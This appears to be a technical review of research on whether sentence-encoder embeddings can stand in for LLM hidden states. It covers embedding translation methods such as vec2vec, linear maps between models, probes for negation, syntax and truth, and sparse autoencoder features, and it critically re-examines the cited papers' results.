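The adversarial loss alone would only make the distribution of translated vectors resemble the target distribution, so the museum sentence could still land where a sentence about interest rates belongs. Cycle consistency can't prevent this if translating back undoes the mistake. In a test translating from the encoder GTE to the encoder GTR, full vec2vec reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.91 among 8,192 candidates. Removing any one of vector-space preservation, cycle consistency, or the adversarial loss on latent vectors reduced accuracy to 0.00.

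Because the translator has no paired embeddings of the same texts to learn from, it has to rely on the overall shapes of the two sets of embeddings. Success therefore suggests that the two encoders arrange texts similarly, which a map fitted on pairs can't establish by itself.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on Natural Questions, translating between five encoders in all 20 directions. Three of the encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella, started from BERT, and at least 99% of their vectors were closest to the right counterpart without any translation. The other 14 directions, between encoders with different starting models, are more informative because untranslated vectors matched only at chance. In these directions, vec2vec matched 82% to 100% of vectors correctly. The paper's introduction mentions cosine similarities of up to 0.96 between translated and true vectors, but the highest in its main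 results is 0.92.

On text unlike its training data, vec2vec's results were mixed. It handled tweets well, with a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.87 among 800 candidates in 18 of the 20 directions. On medical records, accuracy between encoders with different starting models ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. Translation could even make matching worse. GTE's vectors for these records matched E5's 98% of the time untranslated, but only 54% after vec2vec. Jha and colleagues emphasise that cosines remained high on these records, but from GTR to E5 the average cosine was 0.82 while top-1 accuracy was 0.01. Accuracy also varied widely for maps to and from CLIP, the image-and-text model, from 0.00 to 0.72.

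Training was unstable too. Across different starting models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed number of passes over the data. The main results use the best of several attempts. Each full run took one to seven days on a GPU.

### How far a rotation gets

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a nearly orthogonal map. The method has five steps:

1. Center both sets of vectors and rescale each vector to length 1.
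2. Group each set into 20 clusters, and find the pairing of clusters that best matches the cosines between cluster centres in one space to those in the other. Repeat this 30 times, because single attempts are unreliable.
3. Describe every vector by its cosines to the matched centres. For each source vector, average the 50 target vectors with the most similar descriptions, and treat the average as its partner.
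4. Fit a rotation to these artificial pairs.
5. Apply the rotation, find new partners in the target space, refit, and repeat 50 to 100 times. One last adjustment uses 500 clusters.

Each update averages the old matrix with the new one, so the result is only approximately a rotation. On the same five encoders, with about 26,000 texts per side, the method reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 in every direction, in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The GTR and GTE pair needed 30 clusters rather than 20, and some runs from GTR to GTE still ended at about 0.90. Dar tested only on Natural Questions, so it's unclear whether a rotation would also do better on medical records.

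The average cosine can be misleading, as it is for one pair of encoders. The optimal-transport baseline in the table has an advantage over the other methods because the two sets of vectors it tries to match come from the same texts.

| Method, from GTR to E5 | Average cosine to true vector | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| vec2vec | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.49, after centering | 0.98 |

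The first two methods have the same cosine, although one identifies most of the texts and the other identifies none. E5's vectors are strongly anisotropic, so even an average of many of them has a high cosine with each one. mini-vec2vec's cosine is lower partly because of the centering.

A centered cosine of 0.5 is enough for near-perfect retrieval among random texts, because unrelated texts mostly have cosines near 0, but the two encoders can still give a text rather different neighbours. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part that both encoders share and a part private to one encoder. The two parts have equal lengths, and the similarities between texts vary equally in both. The cosine between a text's two vectors is then 0.5 after the best rotation, and retrieval is almost perfect. But the similarities that the two encoders assign to pairs of texts correlate at only 0.5, because half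 of each similarity comes from the private part.

### Why these results don't settle the question for language models

Both studies used only embedding models. The closest to an LLM was a Qwen3 embedding model with 4 billion parameters. Vec2vec translated between this model and GTE, finding the right text among 1,024 candidates 92% of the time in one direction and 88% in the other. The Qwen3 model started as an LLM but was then trained contrastively, which can change the similarity structure considerably.

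Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture, a stronger form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, to networks "trained with the same objective and modality". It therefore doesn't cover an encoder paired with an ordinary LLM, because their objectives differ. The known theory has a similar limit. *Ventriloquist LLMs* cites a theorem under which an invertible linear map relates two models' representations, but notes that the theorem guarantees this only if the models have the same architecture, objective and training data distribution.

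### From Llama's activations to a sentence vector

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) did fit a map from an LLM's activations to an encoder's embeddings, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know how much information the activations contain about a paragraph the LLM has not yet written. The encoder was SONAR, which comes with a decoder that turns its embeddings back into text.

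Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to a million texts from prompts that gave a document type, a title and a few topics. At each paragraph break, the researchers recorded what the attention and feed-forward parts of the last 12 of the model's 28 layers added to the residual stream. They standardised these values and trained a linear map to predict the SONAR vector of the next paragraph from them. SONAR's decoder then converted the predicted vector into a paragraph.

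A second method used no encoder and no training. It inserted the activations from the paragraph break into a copy of Llama with an otherwise blank context and let it continue writing. The baselines were Llama with a blank context, with the first few tokens of the real paragraph, and with the full context. The evaluation used another embedding model to compute the cosine similarity between each output and the original paragraph, and GPT-4o-mini to grade how well they matched in subject and detail.

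| How the paragraph was produced | Cosine to original | Related subject or closer | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First 5 tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Activations placed in blank context | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Encoding the original paragraph with SONAR and decoding it again gave a cosine of 0.94, so SONAR itself was not the main limitation. The map recovers the subject well but the details poorly. For a paragraph about the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto, it produced one about the "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne. The map's result has a higher cosine than the blank-context method's despite having far fewer correct details, which suggests that the cosine depends mostly on getting the subject right.

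This is evidence that a linear map can carry information from an LLM's activations to a sentence vector, but the result has limits. The map runs from the LLM to the encoder, and its target describes the next paragraph rather than the text Llama has read. SONAR's vectors also have to retain enough information to rebuild a text, which isn't required of many encoders trained for search.

The map is also very large. Its input has 73,728 numbers, 3,072 from each of the 24 recorded parts. The researchers trained it on 100,000 paragraphs. With that many inputs and paragraphs, ordinary least squares would explain about 74% of the variation in its training data even if the data were pure noise. The researchers trained the map gradually instead, which usually overfits less. They had about 10 million paragraphs to choose from, but the paper does not specify whether the paragraphs used for scoring were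 separate from those used for training.

Another difficulty is that the prompt already states the topics, so a map could predict the right subject by learning that a text about migraines usually continues with more about migraines. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations can make a model seem to have a plan when it has none, but their blank-context baseline doesn't rule out this explanation because it has no access to the topic. Training a map with only a description of the earlier text as input would test this.

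### Linear maps at the end of two language models

*Ventriloquist LLMs* includes both embedding models and ordinary LLMs, but it doesn't fit maps between the two groups. Its classification experiments translate between five embedding models: one each from OpenAI, Cohere and Google, plus E5-Mistral-7B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The last two appear in the results tables as "Mistral" and "Qwen", which makes them look like ordinary LLMs. Its text-generation experiments translate between instruction-tuned LLMs.

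The study trained a linear classifier on one embedding model's vectors, then gave it translated vectors from another. Accuracy usually fell by no more than about three points when the map was learned from the same kind of text. On news articles in four categories, a classifier trained on OpenAI vectors scored 92.6% on OpenAI vectors and 91.9% on translated Qwen vectors. But a linear classifier choosing among four categories uses at most three directions in the space, so a map could lose almost everything else and still score well.

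To generate text, the study fitted a ridge map from one LLM's final hidden states to another's, token by token, and used the second LLM's output layer to choose each next word. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B's translated states scored 68% through Llama-3-8B's output layer, compared with 70% for Qwen alone and 58% for Llama alone, so the translated states retained Qwen's ability to answer. Among 23 pairs of larger models, success correlated strongly (0.90) with whether the two models split text into the same tokens. This is consistent with the map mainly transferring predictions of the next token, which most sentence encoders never learn to make.

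The study also reports that translation fails before the last layer or two. Accuracy was 0% with maps between layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up Qwen and Llama, and the paper concludes that the models are compatible only near their outputs. But in the test it describes, states mapped from Qwen's layer 14 to Llama's layer 16 went straight to Llama's output layer, skipping the 16 layers in between. Llama's own layer-16 states might also produce nonsense if decoded this way, so even a perfect map could score 0%. A fairer test would insert the translated states at layer 16 and run the rest of Llama.

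In response to doubts about the fit, the paper reports that the map's error was almost exactly zero at every depth. An error that small is very unlikely for a map with 3,584 inputs fitted to about 1.55 million token pairs. The reported figure may instead measure how precisely the solver found the best available map, even if that map fit poorly.

### Directions that agree when positions do not

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found that agreement between LLMs extends well beyond the last layers, especially in middle and deep layers. They compared 19 LLMs and 25 vision models, but no sentence encoder. For each pair of models, they reduced the vectors to the same number of dimensions, whitened them, fitted a rotation on one set of inputs and tested it on another.

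They then measured two cosines, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the aligned vectors of input $i$ in the two models. The first, $\cos(a_i,b_i)$, compares positions, and the second, $\cos(a_i-a_j,\,b_i-b_j)$, compares the directions from one input to another. Between LLMs, the cosine on image captions was 0.36 for positions and 0.73 for directions. When they averaged many examples of each concept, such as "dog", the cosine for directions was 0.91, while the one for positions was still 0.36. For networks with random weights, the cosine for directions was close to zero.

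Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between texts rather than their positions. However, they fitted the rotation on centered vectors and then added each model's mean back, which may account for most of the gap between how well directions and positions match. The mean cancels when one text's vector is subtracted from another's, so it affects positions but not directions. For example, two texts might be at (1, 2) and (−1, 2) in one model and at (1, −2) and (−1, −2) in the other. The direction from one text to the other is the same in both models, but the cosine between each text's two positions is −0.6. Centering would make the positions match perfectly too.

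The same holds on average for real vectors. Write $a_i=\mu_a+u_i$ and $b_i=\mu_b+v_i$, where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the means. For randomly chosen pairs of texts,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[(u_i-u_j)\cdot(v_i-v_j)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2}}=\frac{\mathbb E[u_i\cdot v_i]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert u_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\lVert v_i\rVert^2}}$$

because the deviations average to zero and the cross terms vanish. The left side is roughly the average agreement in direction, and the right side is roughly the agreement in position after centering. So the LLMs' centered positions probably agree at about 0.7 too. This makes the result more useful for comparing an encoder with an LLM, since it suggests that a difference in means can hide much of the agreement.

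Whitening also gives every direction the same variance, so stretching one dimension of the original vectors doesn't change the result unless it changes which dimensions the first reduction keeps. The same stretching can greatly change the cosines between the original vectors. Agreement after whitening and rotation is therefore more like finding that a flexible linear map relates the original spaces than finding that a rotation does.

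### From a good map to a usable stand-in

Suppose a ridge map from an encoder to Llama's layer 16 does well on held-out texts. The encoder's own cosines may still be wrong for Llama, because the dot product of two translated vectors is

$$\hat y_i\cdot\hat y_j=x_i\,WW^\top x_j^\top$$

which matches $x_i\cdot x_j$, up to a common scale, only if $W$ stretches all the directions that the texts occupy by about the same amount. The singular values of $W$ measure these stretches. It's also easy to correlate the cosines before and after translation on held-out texts. If the correlation is low, the researcher should use the translated vectors, and conclusions drawn from the raw embeddings do not inherit the map's good score.

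A map may recover information that Llama doesn't use. One way to test this is to replace the hidden state at a single position with its translated version, run the remaining layers and compare the next-token probabilities with the originals. This doesn't work with averages over tokens, which have no position in the model. It can also make a poor map look good, because later layers may recover missing information from other positions. Pochinkov and colleagues avoid that problem by using a blank context. In their results, Llama's own activations produced supporting facts in 15% of paragraphs, compared with 3% for the map to SONAR, so Llama could use details that the map had lost.

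A few controls help to separate a real match from a map that is simply flexible:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Refit the map after shuffling which vectors belong together | The map is large enough to fit anything |
| Compare a rotation, a ridge map and a small neural network on the same texts | The match depends on a complicated map |
| Hold out whole topics or kinds of document | The map has learned the topics of the training texts |
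| Add paraphrases and near-copies to the retrieval candidates | The map recovers only the general subject |
| Fit the same map to an LLM with random weights | The map recovers the words and nothing the LLM learned |

The researcher must shuffle before fitting the map and should choose the penalty again for each shuffle. The random-weights control is also stricter for a ridge map than it was for Shang and colleagues' rotations. Even an untrained LLM's hidden states depend on the tokens, so a ridge map may predict them fairly well, and only the trained model's improvement over the untrained one counts as evidence.

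Testing a map on kinds of text it was not fitted on can change the conclusion. *Ventriloquist LLMs* fitted its maps between embedding models on Wikipedia articles and film reviews. Accuracy at sorting news into four categories was then 71% to 86%, compared with 92% to 93% for classifiers on the target model's own vectors. Accuracy at sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for was 58% to 66%, compared with 95% to 97%. The paper describes the relation between two models' output spaces as largely independent of the task, which the news results support better than the question results do.

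A learned map is also of little help with closed models, where researchers most want a stand-in. Fitting the map requires hidden states from the LLM, with or without paired texts, and outsiders can't get these from a closed model. A researcher could fit the map on Llama and apply it in a study of GPT-4o, but the translated vectors would still estimate Llama's hidden states.

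## Which properties of meaning carry over

Agreement scores and learned maps both average over all the ways texts differ, but most studies have a narrower focus. An encoder that arranges texts by subject much as an LLM does may be enough for a study of topics, but it could be useless for studying how the LLM represents false claims.

The evidence on individual properties is uneven. Some tests cover only encoders or only LLMs. Some check whether cosine similarity reflects a property, while others check whether a probe can recover it, and these two methods can give opposite results for the same vectors.

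### How cosine and probes can disagree

Take the sentences "The museum opens on Sundays" and "The museum does not open on Sundays." Suppose their vectors have length 1 and differ only along one direction, $t$, which marks negation:

$$v_{\pm}=\sqrt{1-s}\;c\;\pm\;\sqrt{s}\;t$$

Here $c$ is a unit vector for everything the sentences share, at a right angle to $t$, and $s$ is the fraction of each vector's squared length that lies along $t$. The cosine between the two sentence vectors is $(1-s)-s=1-2s$. If $s$ is 0.01, the cosine is 0.98, but a probe that reads the sign along $t$ can still tell the sentences apart every time. A paraphrase such as "You can visit the museum on Sundays" might have a cosine of 0.90 with the first sentence, so cosine similarity would rank the contradiction above the paraphrase.

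*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* looked for differences between what cosine similarity and linear probes show in four BERT-family models. For each sentence, it computed the average of the token vectors, the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text, and the vector of one random token. It measured the cosines between these three vectors on 1,000 sentences in each of six languages. Then it trained a linear probe on each kind of vector for 216 tasks covering word forms, syntax, meaning, discourse and reasoning. The table gives the average scores for word forms, such as whether a noun agrees with its determiner.

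| Model | Cosine between average and special token | Average | Special token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra | near 0 | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 |
| DeBERTa | near 0 | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 |
| BERT | low | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 |
| RoBERTa | high | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 |

Electra's average and special-token vectors are almost at right angles, yet they score almost the same. Its random-token vectors score far worse than the average vectors, even though they point in nearly the same direction. The paper counts DeBERTa as another case of distant vectors with similar performance, but its scores differ by 0.13, which is not small, and by 0.17 on syntax.

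RoBERTa seems to be the opposite case, with similar vectors and very different scores. But many of its special-token scores lie between 0.333 and 0.336. If the score is F1 averaged over two equally common classes, a probe that always gives the same answer scores exactly one third. The probe may therefore have failed to train on these vectors, in which case the low scores are weaker evidence that the vectors lack the information.

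Another experiment tested whether different vectors hold grammatical structure in the same form. It used 4,004 English sentences in 14 patterns, each with a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase, in the singular or plural. A network compressed each sentence vector to five numbers and had to pick the one sentence with the same pattern from eight candidates. A network trained on one kind of Electra vector also worked on the other kinds. The structure must therefore be in a part of the vectors that the cosine between them barely reflects. The network failed completely on DeBERTa's vectors.

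These cosines compare two vectors for the same sentence, whereas a proxy study compares two sentences within one representation. Rotating a representation by a right angle would give every sentence a cosine of 0 with its old vector but leave the similarities between sentences unchanged. So the study is a good reason not to judge two representations by the cosine between their vectors, but it has less bearing on whether their similarity structures reflect grammar. It also excluded contrastively trained encoders and generative LLMs.

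### Topic and paraphrase

Topic is easy to find in both sentence embeddings and LLM hidden states. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, linear classifiers used embeddings to sort news into four categories with 92% to 93% accuracy, and Chan and colleagues trained probes for news topics on hidden states.

In *ALIGN-SIM*, Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) ran the same cosine tests on vectors from five older sentence encoders, OpenAI's embedding model ada-002 and the hidden layers of seven LLMs. One test measured how often a pair of sentences with closely related meanings had a higher cosine than a random pair by a given margin, averaged over several margins. They also ran SentEval, a benchmark that trains a small classifier on frozen vectors. The table shows some of the results as percentages, with the cosine test on pairs of questions from Quora.

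| Model | Cosine test | Sentiment of film reviews | Subjective or objective | Type of question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 91.1 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 84.8 | 76.3 |
| USE | 85.4 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 69.6 |
| SimCSE | 75.0 | 84.2 | 93.8 | 87.4 | 71.2 |
| ada-002 | 60.5 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 | 68.2 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 70.1 |
| Mistral | 63.6 | 91.8 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 61.4 |
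| OLMo | 69.3 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 72.4 |

The encoders SBERT and USE (the Universal Sentence Encoder) clearly lead on the cosine test. With a classifier, the LLMs match or beat them on everything except paraphrase, where SBERT still leads. The paper suggests that LLMs score poorly on cosine because they were trained to generate text. But ada-002, which the paper groups with the LLMs, is an embedding model, and it scores lower on cosine than Llama 3 and has the highest SentEval average of all 13 models.

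A likelier cause is that some models give all sentence pairs similar cosines. If random pairs have a cosine of 0.7, a related pair can't score 0.4 higher. Judging by their description, Mahajan and colleagues did not centre the vectors first, so the test partly measures anisotropy. An encoder and an LLM could rank the same pairs in the same order and still get very different scores on this test.

The similarity between an LLM's representations of paraphrases also depends on the layer. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 sentences of at most ten words. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again in the last. They also ranked all the paraphrases in the set by their cosine similarity to each sentence.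 In the best layer, the sentence's own paraphrase was in the top three 85% of the time. They found broadly the same results in Qwen2-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

So raw hidden states can place paraphrases close together without contrastive training. The test was lenient, though, because the wrong candidates were about other topics. "We must carefully observe the rules" may match "The rules must be followed with care" simply because both concern rules. A harder test is whether a sentence is closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence that uses nearly the same words but means something else.

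### Negation, antonyms and word order

Mahajan and colleagues ran that harder test with antonyms. They replaced one verb or adjective in a sentence with its opposite and checked whether the original was closer to its paraphrase or to the altered version. For all five older encoders, the altered version was usually closer, with most differences in cosine between −0.3 and 0. The LLMs mostly failed too, and the paper describes only Llama 2 as partly able to make the distinction.

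A narrow range of cosines matters less here, because interpreting this result requires only the sign of the difference. Some of the failures may still come from the data, since not all the "paraphrases" in the three datasets are true paraphrases. Two related questions that ask for slightly different things may well differ more than a sentence and its opposite.

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, a later study by Mahajan and colleagues, found a similar result for negation. The average angle between a sentence and its negation is not clearly larger than the average angle between a sentence and its paraphrase in SBERT, SimCSE, Llama 3 or Mistral. The encoders resemble the LLMs here, but only in that cosine similarity is a poor guide to negation for both.

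*ALIGN-SIM* also contains a negation test, but of something else. It pairs a negated sentence with an affirmative one that means the same, as in "The museum isn't open on Mondays" and "The museum is closed on Mondays." A good model should place them close together. SBERT scored 0.757, USE 0.693 and Llama 3 0.441, and the paper concludes that SBERT wins by a wide margin. The score, however, is

$$\cos(S,S')\times(1-\bar c)$$

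where $\bar c$ is the model's average cosine between random sentences. A model with $\bar c=0.5$ would score only 0.5 for two identical sentences. For ada-002, the score was 0.260, and it never exceeded 0.263 even when the only change was one synonym. That is probably close to the highest score it could get. Most of the gap between SBERT and the other models may therefore come from $\bar c$, with little connection to negation.

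Encoders and LLMs differed in their sensitivity to word order. Mahajan and colleagues jumbled sentences by swapping one, two or three pairs of words. In the encoders' embeddings, most sentences with one swap were closer to the original than its paraphrase was. Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo put the paraphrase closer more often, and Llama 2's advantage grew with more swaps. The angles in the later study showed the same contrast. An encoder's cosines therefore can't be relied on to show whether an LLM's representations are sensitive to scrambled text.

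Probes can recover much more information from embeddings than cosine similarity can. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, probes on averaged token vectors had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and scored 0.84 for BERT and 0.94 for Electra and DeBERTa. Another task was to distinguish sentences by the scope of negation, meaning which part of the sentence "not" applies to. An example pair is "The guests who were late did not ever apologise" and "The guests who were not late did ever apologise." Counting words cannot separate these, since both contain "not" and "ever", but the probe on Electra's averaged vectors scored 0.93 on the task.

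Many sentence encoders started from models of this family, so they encoded information about word order and negation before contrastive training. The training may have removed that information or only reduced its effect on cosine similarity. Running the word-swap probe on an encoder and on the model it started from would show which.

### Syntax

Acevedo and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate grammar from meaning inside an LLM. For each sentence, they generated a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush." Each grammatical pattern appears in several pairs.

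They then tested whether the $N$ originals and their $N$ twins have similar neighbours. For sentence $i$, they found its nearest neighbour among the originals and looked up that neighbour's twin. Let $r_i^{B}$ be its rank by distance from the twin of $i$, and $r_i^{A}$ the same rank with originals and twins exchanged. The score is

$$1-\frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i r_i^{B}+\sum_i r_i^{A}\Big)$$

If the two arrangements are unrelated, the ranks average about $N/2$ and the score is about 0. If they have the same nearest neighbours, the score is close to 1.

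When the vectors of the last six tokens were concatenated, the score stayed above 0.7 in every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Averaging them lowered the score, though never below 0.4. For paraphrases, averaging raised the score, presumably because it discards word positions and paraphrases order their words differently. Average pooling, the usual choice, therefore makes an LLM's representations appear to reflect meaning more, and grammar less, than its separate token vectors do.

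To find out whether grammar and meaning occupy different directions, the researchers averaged the vectors of all the twins that share a pattern. They called this average a syntactic centroid, $S$. A semantic centroid was the average over translations of the sentence into six languages. They removed the part of a sentence vector $x$ that lies along a centroid:

$$x-\frac{x\cdot S}{\lVert S\rVert^2}\,S$$

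The table shows the effect on two tests, each at its best layer. One uses a linear probe to identify the grammatical pattern, and the other uses cosine similarity to find the paraphrase.

| Part removed | Pattern named correctly | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's grammar | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 |
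| Another pattern's grammar | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing the syntactic centroid made it easier to find paraphrases by cosine, so the ordinary cosine between hidden states mixes grammar with meaning, which makes it a worse measure of meaning. The separation is incomplete, however. Removing the syntactic centroid also reduced the similarity of paraphrases on the neighbour score, especially in the central layers, where the two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length.

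Acevedo and colleagues did not test a sentence encoder, but the angles reported in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* give a hint of what one would show. Changing a sentence from active to passive turned its SBERT and SimCSE vectors about 60% as far as a paraphrase did, but turned its Llama 3 and Mistral vectors about as far as a paraphrase did. This would fit encoders giving less weight to grammar than LLMs do, although the change also alters the last word, which matters if the LLM vectors come from the last token. Running an encoder on the syntax twins would help check this and take little compute, since they are public and short.

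### Truth of a statement

"The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" have the same subject and differ by one word. Cosine similarity is unlikely to separate true statements from false ones, so researchers look for representations of truth by probing a model's hidden states, or by changing those states and observing the model's answer.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) took the second approach with five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. They gave each model simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals and asked it to answer "Yes" if the statement was accurate and "No" if it wasn't. They trained a vector to turn "No" into "Yes" when added to the hidden states of a false statement, turn "Yes" into "No" when removed from those of a true one, and leave the model's text on other prompts unchanged.

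A single direction switched between 98.6% and 100% of the answers, and worked best at the last token and at 60% to 75% of the model's depth. Yu and colleagues then trained sets of up to five orthogonal directions and tested random mixtures from the cone they form, in which no direction has a negative weight. Mixtures of five directions switched every answer in Qwen2.5-7B and 97.3% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 27.1% in Gemma-2-2B. The larger models thus have several independent directions that control the answer.

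It is less certain that these directions represent truth. In every prompt of this format, "Yes" is the right answer to a true statement and "No" to a false one, so a direction that only makes the model more inclined to say "Yes" would pass both tests. Asking whether each statement is false would separate the two explanations, because a truth direction that pushed the model toward "Yes" before should then push it toward "No".

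This experiment has no direct counterpart for encoders, since an encoder gives no answers that could change. Researchers could still train a probe on each kind of vector, using the same statements. However, a probe might learn only that "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often occur together, which an encoder can capture without representing truth. Adding negated statements makes this shortcut fail, since "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" is true even though the tower and the city don't match. Testing a probe trained on cities with statements about chemical elements would also make it harder for the probe to succeed by learning facts about one subject.

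Layer depth is another reason for caution. Earlier evidence suggested that an encoder would best match an LLM's middle layers, which is also roughly where paraphrases are most alike. If the truth directions work best somewhat later, an encoder could match the middle layers well but miss what the LLM represents a few layers after them.

### Implied meaning and the speaker's attitude

In *Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that embedding models mostly learn what a text states outright rather than what it implies. For example, "Bart managed to pass the test" suggests that nobody expected him to, and "Sam quit smoking" implies that he used to smoke. They attribute this focus on explicit meaning to training pairs drawn largely from search and simple sentence comparisons, and to benchmarks that reward it.

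They tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets. Three of the datasets cover what an utterance implies, presupposes or refers to. One covers stance, meaning whether the writer is for or against something. The other three cover implicit hate speech, social bias and the political leaning of news articles. The baseline was a "bag of tokens", which represents a text only by the tokens it contains. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

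| Model | Implied | Presupposed | Stance | Implicit hate | Political leaning | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 48.5 | 54.1 | 51.3 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Bag of tokens | 56.5 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 41.6 | 62.2 |
| SBERT | 61.7 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 60.8 | 47.9 | 64.8 |
| Stella | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 60.4 | 54.4 | 69.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 78.1 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 74.9 |
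| GTE-Qwen | 73.4 | 87.3 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 75.2 |
| OpenAI, large | 76.0 | 80.2 | 83.7 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 75.0 |

SBERT does only marginally better than the bag of tokens overall, and slightly worse on presupposition and stance. Sun and colleagues conclude that even the best models do only marginally better, but the converted LLMs, E5-Mistral and GTE-Qwen, gain about 13 points on average, and E5-Mistral gains 30 on political leaning. The choice of encoder therefore makes a large difference. If a study used SBERT to measure how an LLM groups news by political slant, much of what it measured would probably be vocabulary.

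The study didn't test any LLM before its conversion to a sentence encoder, so it can't show that E5-Mistral inherited its advantage from Mistral or that Mistral's hidden states contain at least as much information. The results are compatible with both claims, but E5-Mistral is also much larger than SBERT and had different training data, which could explain the advantage instead. Some tasks trained a classifier while others relied on similarity between embeddings, so a low average can mean either that the information is missing or that cosine similarity doesn't reflect it.

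SentEval results are available for both sentence encoders and LLMs on attitudes that a text expresses openly. Classifiers trained on the models' vectors identified the sentiment of film reviews with 90.0% accuracy for SBERT, 90.7% for Llama 3 and 91.8% for Mistral. The LLMs led by two to three points at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. An encoder is therefore a reasonable stand-in for testing whether a simple classifier can read such attitudes from an LLM. However, similar accuracy doesn't mean that both kinds of vector represent attitude in the same way, and it is little evidence about irony or hints.

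### Do interpretable features match?

All these tests start from a property that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works the other way round. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of just a few of them. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the usual form for a hidden state $x$:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

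ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets that are the same for every input. Training makes $\hat x$ resemble $x$ while a penalty keeps most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

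*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that sparse autoencoder features from an LLM's residual stream scored much higher on an automated measure of interpretability than random directions and other baselines. One feature responded to closing parentheses. *LangFIR* reports that other features capture syntactic patterns or whether the model recognises a named entity.

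Sentence embeddings have interpretable directions too. *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings* (Tehenan, 2025) reports a method for finding them and combining them into richer meanings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) trained SAEs on 90 million texts embedded by two current models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features. In the largest one for the Gemini model, the paper found 114,762 pairs of a broad feature and a narrower one within it. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

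Besides topic features, the SAEs had features for spelling, such as whether the input starts with "a" or with "ab". Current encoders evidently keep some surface detail that has little to do with meaning, and a probe might detect it even if it barely affects cosine similarity.

Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. This matters because SAE features have a reputation for changing with the size of the SAE, which would make any match between models hard to trust. Some features do change: in a small SAE, one feature responded both to the word "transform" and to questions about the Transformers toys, while larger SAEs had separate features for the two. Peng and colleagues explain the matches with a theory in which each representation has a fixed set of basic features, and larger SAEs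 recover more of them, starting with the most common. The theory concerns one representation at a time, so it doesn't imply that an encoder and an LLM share the same set.

Sentence-encoder embeddings and a language model's internal representations lie in different spaces, so comparing their directions can't show which properties of meaning carry over. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by matching features that are active in the same places, whatever their directions. It ran two small language models with different architectures, Pythia-70M and Mamba-130M, over the same 10 million tokens and recorded where each SAE feature was active.

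With some changes, the same method could compare an encoder with an LLM. An encoder's features have one value per text and an LLM's have one per token, so a researcher would first have to reduce each LLM feature to one value per text, for instance by taking its highest activation. With 131,072 encoder features to choose from, nearly every LLM feature will seem to match one of them well by chance. Choosing the matches on half the texts and scoring them on the other half removes this bias.

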